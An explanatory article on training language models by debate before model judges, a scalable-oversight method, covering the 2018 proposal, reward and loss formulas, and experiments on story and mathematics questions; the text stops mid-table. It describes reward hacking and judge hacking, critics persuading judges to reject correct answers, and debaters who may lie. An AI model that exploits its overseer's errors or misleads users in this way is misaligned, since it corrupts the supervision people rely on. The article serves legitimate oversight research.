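# Training language models to debate before model judges, and whether the gains reach questions without an answer key

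## What is debate training, and what does it mean for a question to lack an answer key?

In debate training, copies of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, argue against each other before a judge. The judge reads the arguments and picks a winner, and training then adjusts the model to win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. It is part of research on scalable oversight, or how people can keep supervising AI systems whose work they can no longer check themselves.

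### Rewarding answers that the supervisor cannot check

Most debate training relies on reinforcement learning. The model produces an output and receives a score for it, called the reward. Training then changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For instance, a model learning to summarise news stories might write several summaries of one story and receive the highest reward for the one a reader likes best.

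Someone or something has to supply that reward, and Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard this is. People can label photographs, so a model can learn by copying them. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has landed one. On harder tasks, the supervisor can neither produce the right answer nor tell whether a given answer is right, even after reading an explanation of it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give examples of what makes checking difficult. Checking the solution to a graduate physics problem takes expertise, checking a literature review takes time, and finding a race condition in code (a bug that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order) takes careful reasoning.

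A supervisor who cannot check answers ends up rewarding the ones that look right. Over training, the model gets better at producing such answers, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) call this reward hacking, and they include flattery, bragging and misleading the user among its results. When the supervisor is the judge of a debate, it is usually called judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right.

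### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested a game in which a second copy of the model looks for flaws that the supervisor would miss.

1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
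5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. The judge needs only an instruction, for example to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and a person who hears only that cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Her opponent, Bob, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and that neither debater expects to overturn. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. If both debaters are strong, though, each has attacked the weakest point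 in the other's case, so the line of argument they followed is evidence about the lines they left out. They compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end and see who played better.

They also describe a mathematical case in which the idea works exactly. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below a million, and the judge can add and can test one number for primality but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, a single number remains, and the judge tests it. Bob cannot win if Alice is truthful.

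Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a general version of this result. A judge limited to a reasonable number of steps (polynomial time) can assess a single proposed answer to any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If the same judge hears a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The three authors offer this as an analogy and do not expect real models to achieve it.

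Whether this works depends on what they call the central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that training will settle into an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the prime-counting game the claim can be proved, because every dispute shrinks to a test that the judge can carry out. For debates in ordinary language, whether it holds is an empirical question. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked whether it holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check.

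*AI safety via debate* (2018) raises several doubts about the method it proposes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows one. Some human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. The paper adds that a reader could reasonably believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. All of these worries apply especially to philosophy, where disputes can seldom be reduced to anything like a primality test.

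In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so Irving and his co-authors tried a toy version with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose their moves by search, without training. The experiment mattered more because it introduced a way to study debate when no available system could think better than its human judge, which was to let the debaters know more than the judge. Many later studies with language models do the same by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see.

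### A way of training, with no debate afterwards

Several other methods are also called debate. In some, a group of models discusses a user's question in rounds and then votes, to give that user a better answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The 2018 proposal uses debate to train the model before anybody uses it. After training, Irving and colleagues write, the model can stop after step 2 of the game, where it gives its answer, without an opponent or judge. The traveller who asks about holidays just reads "Alaska". The hope is that the earlier debates have trained the model away from answers that an opponent could refute.

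OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account that accompanied the proposal, describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". Experimenters also run debates between models without training them. This takes fewer resources and can suggest what training would do, but a good verdict in such a debate does not itself improve the models.

### Who argues, who judges and who supplies the reward

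A debater is a model that argues before a judge and earns reward when the judge sides with it, as Alice and Bob do in the holiday example. The judge is the model or person that reads the arguments and gives the verdict. Irving and his co-authors had human judges in mind, but because human time is expensive, models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. In the training experiments since then, the judge has been a model, usually weaker than the debaters and usually with fixed weights. Kenton and colleagues, for example, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before a judge from the smaller Flash Lite line. They chose a weaker judge to imitate a future in which last year's model supervises next year's.

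In self-play, a model trains by competing against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. In a debate, the same model argues for Alaska under one prompt and for Bali under another, so the two sides stay matched in strength as the model improves. In some debates, the copies have different roles. A proposer offers an answer, such as a worked solution to a math problem, and a critic attacks or assesses it.

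Researchers most often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the lone expert argues for the correct answer only half the time. For example, Arnesen and colleagues used a question about why a family in a short story is travelling. A consultant might have to persuade a judge who has not read the story that the family hopes to make money, with no opponent to quote the passage about settling new planets. Consultancy is a simplified picture of ordinary training from feedback, where a model presents its answer and the supervisor hears no other side.

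Two further terms describe where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it comes from a model's verdict. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made this approach well known with *Constitutional AI* (2022), training an assistant to avoid harmful replies using a short list of written principles, without human labels marking which replies were harmful. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named by Lambert and colleagues in *Tulu 3* (2024), the reward comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, for example, a program compares the model's final answer with the stored answer and, in the simplest version, returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

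Debate training with a model judge is a form of AI-feedback training in which the judge is shown an objection before deciding. It is appealing for tasks that cannot be checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of feedback training, treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement, because subjective and context-dependent tasks have no external checker.

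### Three situations that "unverifiable" runs together

An answer key is a stored set of correct answers used to check verdicts or solutions. People discussing AI training often call a task unverifiable when no key is available. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values as tasks without ground truth. These tasks lack a key for different reasons, and those reasons affect what an experiment can show.

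Sometimes an answer key exists, but the experimenters keep it out of the training. Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and had the correct answers. In their debate runs, they deliberately based the reward on the judge's verdicts and used the answers only to measure how training was going. They would have rewarded correct answers directly if their goal had been to train the best possible mathematics model. Withholding the key simulates not having one, while still letting the experimenters see every mistake the judge makes.

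In other cases nobody has a key, but people could make one with a lot of work. A long research report, say a hundred pages on whether quantitative easing works, contains hundreds of claims that experts could check given enough time. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a system that writes such reports, says that their accuracy is hard to check and that checking it would take substantial extra labour. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses one benchmark with 9,430 scoring criteria, which took more than 400 hours of expert review, and another with 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. Even then the key is partial, because it tends to leave out qualities that are hard to score, which may be the ones a reader cares about most. Under the Step-DeepResearch guidelines, for example, a criterion can ask whether a report cites the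 relevant article of the civil code, but not whether the discussion is "sufficient and comprehensive", because that is too vague to score.

Many philosophical questions have no accepted answer key, and spending money would not produce one. One example is whether knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it and their belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* retells a counterexample from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around the year 770. Travellers on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true and justified, yet it seems wrong to say that they knew it. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and philosophers have since proposed many repairs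 to the definition, but according to the encyclopedia, none has won wide acceptance.

Philosophers also disagreed on this question in a survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). Of the about one thousand who answered it, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32.2% favoured some other analysis, 30.6% held that knowledge has no analysis, and 13.9% gave another response. According to the encyclopedia, few contemporary epistemologists think the justified-true-belief account is adequate. The two findings may be compatible, since the survey covered philosophers of every specialism, but anyone writing an answer key would first have to decide whose opinions to count.

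A question without an answer key may still have a correct answer. A coin that nobody looks at has still landed one way or the other, and there may be a fact about what knowledge is. But there is no record that the people best placed to judge would accept as settling the question. Expert review can produce a key for the report on quantitative easing, at least where the experts agree, but experts disagree about what knowledge is.

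The debate-training experiments so far have all used questions with an answer key. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) names three earlier studies that trained models through debate. One used questions about short stories, and the other two used mathematics problems. An earlier experiment at Anthropic, which Radhakrishnan describes in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, also used questions about stories. We can only infer whether these results carry over to a question such as the one about knowledge, which has no answer key and may lead to disputes that no quotation or calculation can settle.

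### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

In a debate experiment, "accuracy" can mean judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the answer key, or answer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's own answer matches it. One can rise while the other falls, as in this invented example. Before training, the proposer solves 60 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 50 of the correct solutions and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Answer accuracy is 60% and judge accuracy is 80%. After training, the proposer solves 75, but the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject 30 of those correct solutions, and the judge also rejects all 25 wrong ones. Answer accuracy has risen to 75% and judge accuracy has fallen to 70%.

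Arnesen and colleagues measured judge accuracy. They assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and counted the judge as correct if it put more than 50% probability on the right answer. Because the debaters did not choose their answers, the design cannot show whether training made the model more likely to answer correctly. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer write its own solution and say they are interested in the accuracy of those solutions, though they also track how well the judge tells right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues, who ran debates without training, score the proposer and the judge separately. They avoid plain accuracy for the judge because, if 90% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 90% while providing no information.

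For a training method, answer accuracy is closer to the goal than judge accuracy, since the user sees the answer and never the debate. Julian Michael, who co-authored the short-story experiment, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the work up to then had shown that supervisors could become more accurate, while the aim was to make the trained models more accurate. Judge accuracy still matters because the judge's verdict is the reward, so a judge that is often wrong may train the model in the wrong direction.

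Both measures require an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates, again without training, on moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, so they could not compute judge accuracy. Instead, they recorded which side persuaded the judge and whether models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. A debate about justified true belief would likewise yield a winner, a transcript and perhaps the judge's stated confidence, but nothing to show whether the verdict was right.

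## How is a model trained to win debates against itself?

Debate training needs a rule that turns the judge's verdict into a reward and a procedure that uses the reward to update the model's weights. Researchers have tried three main methods. In a 2023 Anthropic experiment and a 2024 New York University study, each debater defended an assigned answer. In experiments from 2026, one debater worked out its own answer and the other attacked it.

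### One argument for each answer

Ansh Radhakrishnan describes the simplest recipe in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A version of Claude 2 debated questions about passages that the judge could not read. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one.

1. The same model receives two prompts, one asking for an argument for answer A and the other for answer B.
2. It writes each argument without seeing the opposing one.
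3. A program compares the quotations with the passage and labels each one verified or unverified.
4. The judge reads the question, the two answers and the two arguments, and picks A or B.
5. Each argument receives a reward that depends on how strongly the judge favoured its side.

The reward uses the judge's logits, the raw scores a language model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The argument for A gets a reward equal to the judge's logit for "A" minus its logit for "B", and the argument for B gets the negative of that. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so if the judge puts 80% on A and 20% on B, the argument for A gets ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the argument for B gets −1.39.

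This scale has no upper limit, and it gives large rewards for near-certainty. Raising the judge's confidence from 98% to 99% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 67%.

The model is then trained on both arguments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes in one update. At first, Radhakrishnan added a second reward from a preference model, which scores how good a response looks in general. Further experiments with only the judge's verdict as the reward gave similar results.

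Each debater writes only an opening statement, which should anticipate the most obvious objections, and never replies to its opponent. Radhakrishnan chose this format because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The opponent still matters, because the judge compares the two arguments and the stronger one wins.

In some runs, the judge was trained alongside the debater, using a share of the questions to learn to predict the correct answer. The formula for the debater's reward stayed the same, but the answer key now affected the reward indirectly, through the training of the judge that supplied it.

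### Comparing two versions of the same speech

Arnesen and colleagues kept the hidden text and the assigned answers, and added a second round. The debaters write their opening speeches at the same time, read each other's, and then write a second speech each. The judge reads all four speeches and gives a probability for each side. It is a version of GPT-4-Turbo whose weights stay fixed while the debaters train.

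The debater was Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, modified to read whole stories. Before any self-play, it learned to imitate existing debate speeches, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The training data contained 2,574 speeches, 564 from debates between people and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo. Another 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions and replies kept the model from forgetting how to follow instructions.

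The NYU Alignment Research Group explained in an earlier update on this line of work why imitation training came first. Without it, open models often ran out of space before reaching their main argument, or sounded like high school debaters, even opening with "Good morning, judge". Fine-tuning on just 102 transcripts of human debates made them briefer, more combative and better at using evidence.

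The self-play stage needs pairs of speeches that defend the same answer in the same situation, with a score for each speech. Arnesen and colleagues get these from "branching rollouts", where a rollout is one play-through of the debate.

1. The experimenters pick one side at random as the target.
2. The target writes two alternative openings and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the first round.
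3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and its opponent writes one. There are now four complete debates.
4. The judge reads each debate and states its confidence in the target's side.
5. A second speech is worth the judge's confidence at the end of its debate. An opening is worth the average over the two debates that contain it.

In an invented example, two debates that follow the first opening leave the judge 85% and 75% confident in the target, so the opening's score is the average, 0.8. Two debates that follow the second opening leave the judge 90% and 30% confident, for a score of 0.6. The first opening counts as better, even though the most convincing single debate began with the second, because the score reflects how the rest of the debate tends to go.

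Each branching rollout gives one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. With both sides of 1,252 questions, that makes 7,512 pairs.

The last step is a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO takes two outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The standard version records only which output was better, so it treats scores of 0.8 and 0.6 exactly like scores of 0.61 and 0.60. Arnesen and colleagues keep the size of the gap by converting the two scores into a target probability. Training then minimises this quantity, called the loss:

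$$L = H\big(P(y_0 \succ y_1),\; P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1)\big) + \alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_w)$$

where

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

$$P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_0) - \beta\, d(y_1)\big)$$

$$d(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y|x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, including the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches.
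- $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two alternative speeches, and $y_w$ is whichever of them has the higher score.
- $r(y)$ is the score of a speech, the judge's expected final confidence in the side it defends.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma$ sets how much a gap in confidence counts. For debaters it was 7.
- $P$ is the target, meaning how strongly the model should prefer $y_0$ to $y_1$.
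- $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, writes speech $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for a fixed reference model, from which training should not stray too far.
- $d(y)$ is the difference between the logarithms of those two probabilities. It is positive if training has made the speech more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
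- $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. It was 0.5.
- $P_\theta$ is the preference implied by the model's current weights.
- $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when $P_\theta$ equals $P$.
- $\alpha$, set to 0.005, is the weight of a small extra term meant to make the better speech more likely in absolute terms.

For the two openings in the example, 7 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.6 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the target is an 80% preference for the first opening. While the model still matches the reference, $d$ is zero for both openings and the implied preference is 50%. Training on this pair raises that preference until it reaches 80%. With β at 0.5, this happens once the ratio of the first opening's probability to the second's has grown by a factor of $e^{2.8}$, or about 16. Standard DPO would set the target at 100%, which the model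 can approach but never reach, so training would keep raising the preference. The pair of second speeches scored 0.85 and 0.75 has a target of only 67%, while the pair scored 0.9 and 0.3 has a target of 99%.

Arnesen and colleagues print the final term of the loss with a plus sign. Read literally, this means that minimising the term would make the better speech less likely. They want the opposite, so the term is best read as shorthand for the usual fine-tuning loss, which falls as that speech becomes more likely.

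They also tried two other rewards, the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its logit, the scale the Anthropic experiment used. Debaters trained with either one won roughly 70% of debates against debaters trained with standard DPO, but only 41% and 42% against debaters trained on plain confidence. With plain confidence, a rise from 10% to 20% adds as much reward as a rise from 70% to 80%.

The team ran the whole cycle twice. After the first pass, the improved model generated new debates. The second pass started again from the fine-tuned model and trained it on the pairs from both sets of debates. To save memory, the team trained only a small set of added weights.

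Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants in nearly the same way, but rewarded them based on how confident the judge was after hearing only one side.

### A proposer, a critic and a vote

When experimenters assign the answers, debaters spend half of their training defending wrong ones and never practise finding the right one. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues instead let the proposer, called Alice, solve a mathematics problem itself. The critic, called Bob, then argues against the solution.

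1. The proposer reads the problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In some runs, the proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the problem and all the visible text, and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
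5. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

Each side's reward is its share of the eight votes, so the two rewards always add up to 1. If six votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Averaging eight votes gives a steadier signal than using one, because a model can give different verdicts on the same text. When there is a rebuttal, it earns the same reward as the solution.

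A player's reward depends on penalties as well as votes. It loses reward in proportion to how far its critique or rebuttal exceeds the word limit, and it receives −1 in place of its whole reward if it fails to format its private reasoning correctly. A program can enforce these rules without knowing the correct answer.

**Private reasoning.** Neither the judge nor the opponent sees the players' private reasoning, and it doesn't count toward the word limit. A critic can therefore test several suspected errors and report only the one that turns out to be real. When the research group Arcadia Alignment ran debates without hidden reasoning to save money, critics would announce a flaw, work out that it wasn't one, and move on to the next. By the time they found a real error, the judge had become less likely to accept their claims.

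**Shared weights.** A single model plays both roles, as is usual in self-play. In debates without a rebuttal, about half of each training batch trains the model as proposer and half as critic, and both halves update the same weights. Two separate models would take twice the memory, but with shared weights, learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its single-player value to keep the two-player training stable.

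For each problem, the system picks one turn at random to train. It plays any earlier turns once, samples several alternatives for the chosen turn, and plays each of those to the end. The alternatives all respond to the same situation, so their rewards are comparable, and only the chosen turn affects the update. Arnesen and colleagues branch at every turn the target takes, so each extra round doubles the number of debates. Branching at one turn avoids that growth. The update uses a proprietary reinforcement-learning algorithm and changes all the model's weights.

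The critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, so the reward encourages it to attack correct solutions too. One version of its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward stayed the same, so following this instruction would have lowered the critic's reward. Training produced the same one-sided behaviour as a prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win, but they used it to label answers and did not train any debaters.

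A second 2026 experiment of this kind, by Wells and colleagues, used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as the debater and again used a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues say the debater could already solve most of the easier problems in that study, and they think this is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

### Why only the first answer survives

As in the 2018 proposal, the developers keep only the proposer's first response after training. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say the later turns exist only to make the training reward accurate. They mostly do not mind what the critic does, as long as the proposer's first response is correct and aligned. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and accept that the critic may lie.

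This works only if the judge can usually recognize bad criticism. If the critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, the proposer loses reward for being right, and the critic worsens the training signal it was supposed to improve. In preliminary runs without a word limit, this made the proposer's accuracy collapse.

Another concern is that the critic shares weights with the model that answers users, so discarding the critic's text does not undo that model's training in one-sided attacks. The model practised these attacks under a particular prompt, so the habit may never appear elsewhere. But the experiments measured answers to mathematics problems, and Kenton and colleagues leave effects on sycophancy and deception to future work.

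### How the recipes differ

| | *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Arnesen and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Assigned | Assigned | Proposer chooses its answer; critic argues against it |
| Turn order | One speech each, neither seeing the other's | Two rounds of simultaneous speeches | Solution, then critique, then an optional rebuttal |
| Judge during debate training | Fixed in some runs, trained in others | Fixed | Fixed |
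| Reward | Difference between the judge's two logits | Judge's expected final confidence | Share of eight votes |
| Update rule | PPO | Modified DPO | Proprietary reinforcement learning |

Turn order affects who has the advantage. With simultaneous speeches, neither side can tailor its opening to the other's. A critic that speaks second can look for the strongest objection to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write one that will withstand any objection. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a clear advantage for the critic. A rebuttal gives the proposer the last word but adds a turn of model output to every debate.

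Other training methods are also called debate, but their reward doesn't come from a judge. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) trains groups of models that discuss mathematics problems, and rewards them in each round by comparing their answers with stored ones. A method like this could not run on a question without an answer key.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests a protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim where it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. Much stronger models then judge the simple claims, and their rulings determine the rewards. The estimator's penalty is the square of its error, so giving a false claim a probability of 0.9 results in a penalty of 0.81. The prover and estimator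 start from the same small Llama model but have separate weights. This small study reverses the usual setup because the reward comes from models stronger than the players.

### Imitating training by picking the best of several attempts

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers often approximate it with best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives a rough idea of what the model would do if it were trained to score well with that judge.

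The best speech in a debate depends on what the opponent writes, and experimenters have handled this in different ways. The Anthropic experiment scored each argument against a dummy opponent that wrote only a sentence of the form "Based on the passage, the correct answer is B". The NYU Alignment Research Group generated two simulated speeches for the opposing side and scored each candidate speech against both.

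Arcadia Alignment went further in 2026 by letting both players optimise. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge scored every pair. The method first calculated how well each solution would score against a critic that picks the most damaging of several critiques. The proposer then picked the solution that scored best against that critic.

Suppose two solutions have three possible critiques each. Depending on which critique it reads, the judge gives the first solution a 0.9, 0.8 or 0.2 probability of being correct, and the second 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. Against a critic that chooses at random, the first solution averages 0.63 and the second 0.60, so the proposer should choose the first. Against a critic that always finds its best attack, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.5, so the proposer should choose the second. If the first solution contains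 a real error that only one critique identifies, the stronger critic has steered the proposer away from a flawed solution.

The strength of each player's optimisation can be adjusted without new samples. Suppose the solutions are ranked from worst to best, and the proposer draws n of the 50 with replacement and keeps the best. The chance of choosing the solution at rank k is

$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^n$$

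The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the chance that every draw ranks below k. The top solution has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. This method lets researchers vary the proposer and the critic separately, which is hard in a real training run.

The method is still expensive. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one problem takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost around $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each extra round multiplies the number of calls. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof.

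Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N applies enough optimization pressure to be informative. Choosing the best of ten or so samples moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. In some settings, the proposer's accuracy fell while its win rate rose, as happens when a model learns to exploit its judge. The group considers success under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

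Best-of-N cannot show how learning on one problem affects the next, because it makes a fresh selection for every problem, whereas training changes weights that the model then uses on all of them. If a phrase persuades the judge whatever the topic, training can reinforce it thousands of times until the model uses it everywhere. Kenton and colleagues suspect this matters a great deal, because a judge's weaknesses may vary less from problem to problem than the mathematical skills needed.

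Best-of-N can also only choose from what the model already writes. A tactic that appears once in a million samples will almost never appear in a set of 50, but training can reach it gradually by first rewarding milder versions.

The two methods have given different results on whether the critic needs to be optimised. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the proposer was about as accurate with an optimised critic as with an ordinary prompted one. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that critics with fixed weights did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must be trained together with the proposer. The experiments used different models, judges and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a prompted critic may be good enough when the proposer only picks its best attempt, and fail when the proposer has been trained to win against it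 over a whole training run.

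## Did trained debaters make judges more accurate on texts the judge could not read?

Anthropic's 2023 experiment and the 2024 New York University study both trained debaters on questions about texts that the judge could not read. Only the New York University study found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate, and the gain was small, about four percentage points. Both took their questions from a dataset that researchers had already used to test debates between people.

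### Long stories with one tempting wrong answer

The dataset is QuALITY (short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a 2022 collection of four-option multiple-choice questions about long passages. Most debate experiments use its hard subset. A question counts as hard if most readers given only 45 seconds with the passage got it wrong and readers given unlimited time got it right.

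Experimenters usually keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. A judge that guesses is therefore right about half the time.

Many of the passages are old science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used stories averaging 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, and chose fiction so that judges could not answer from general knowledge. This worked, since in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

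In the hidden-text setup, the debaters read the whole passage and the judge sees only the parts they quote. The debaters therefore know more than the judge, as in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits.

As in the Anthropic recipe, a program labels each quotation verified or unverified, and instructions tell the judge to trust only the verified ones. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, explain that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their model judge was less accurate with the arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations. It was most accurate with the quotations alone, because the arguments helped the side that was wrong.

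The judge sees very little of the passage. Michael and colleagues limited each debater to quoting 250 characters per turn, and their human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

### A factory or a prison?

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* includes a transcript in which the judge must decide whether a character called Dan used a flying "carrier" to take another character, Blote, to a time machine factory or to a prison.

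The debater defending the factory recounts the events in order. Blote wants a time machine, so Dan looks in a directory and finds "Time, Incorporated" on Maple Street. Dan tells Blote that the firm makes and sells the machines. The carrier flies toward a flat roof, and Blote remarks that they must have reached the assembly area. The program verified all three quotations supporting this account.

The debater arguing for the prison quotes a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and the carrier passes through a barred door. It also anticipates the other side's case by arguing that Dan pointed out a building at random and that no real factory was there. The program verifies the quotation about the building but marks the one about the barred door as unverified.

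According to the answer key, Dan took Blote to a prison. A judge that followed its instructions would have trusted three quotations for the wrong answer, while the best evidence for the right answer came with a warning. The program can reject a genuine passage because of a small copying error, and Radhakrishnan says the check was somewhat strict and treated harmless slips like invented quotations. The published transcript stops just before the judge's verdict.

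Verification stops debaters from inventing evidence, but they can still choose it selectively. Every quotation offered for the factory is in the story. The judge also needed the next part of the plot, and only the opponent had a reason to supply it.

### Results with people and untrained models

Arnesen and colleagues recount that the first debates on QuALITY questions, in two studies from 2022, did not make judges more accurate. People wrote the debates, which had one or two turns. The judges could look at the story for a limited time, so the debaters had less of an advantage over them.

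Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop. To reward honest probabilities and discourage endless debates, they scored each judge by

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with 50% scores −1. One who reaches 80% after two extra rounds scores about −0.42.

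Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison is also less clean than a proper trial, because the team added consultancy months after the debates had started and the participants changed over that time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges of consultancies would have done better on average by flipping a coin at the start.

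With GPT-4 as the debater, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, it convinced the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people, so an opponent had little to correct.

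In early 2024, Khan and colleagues made model debaters more persuasive without training them. In their strongest setup, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds. This time, both human judges and a model judge were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

| Debaters | Judges | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
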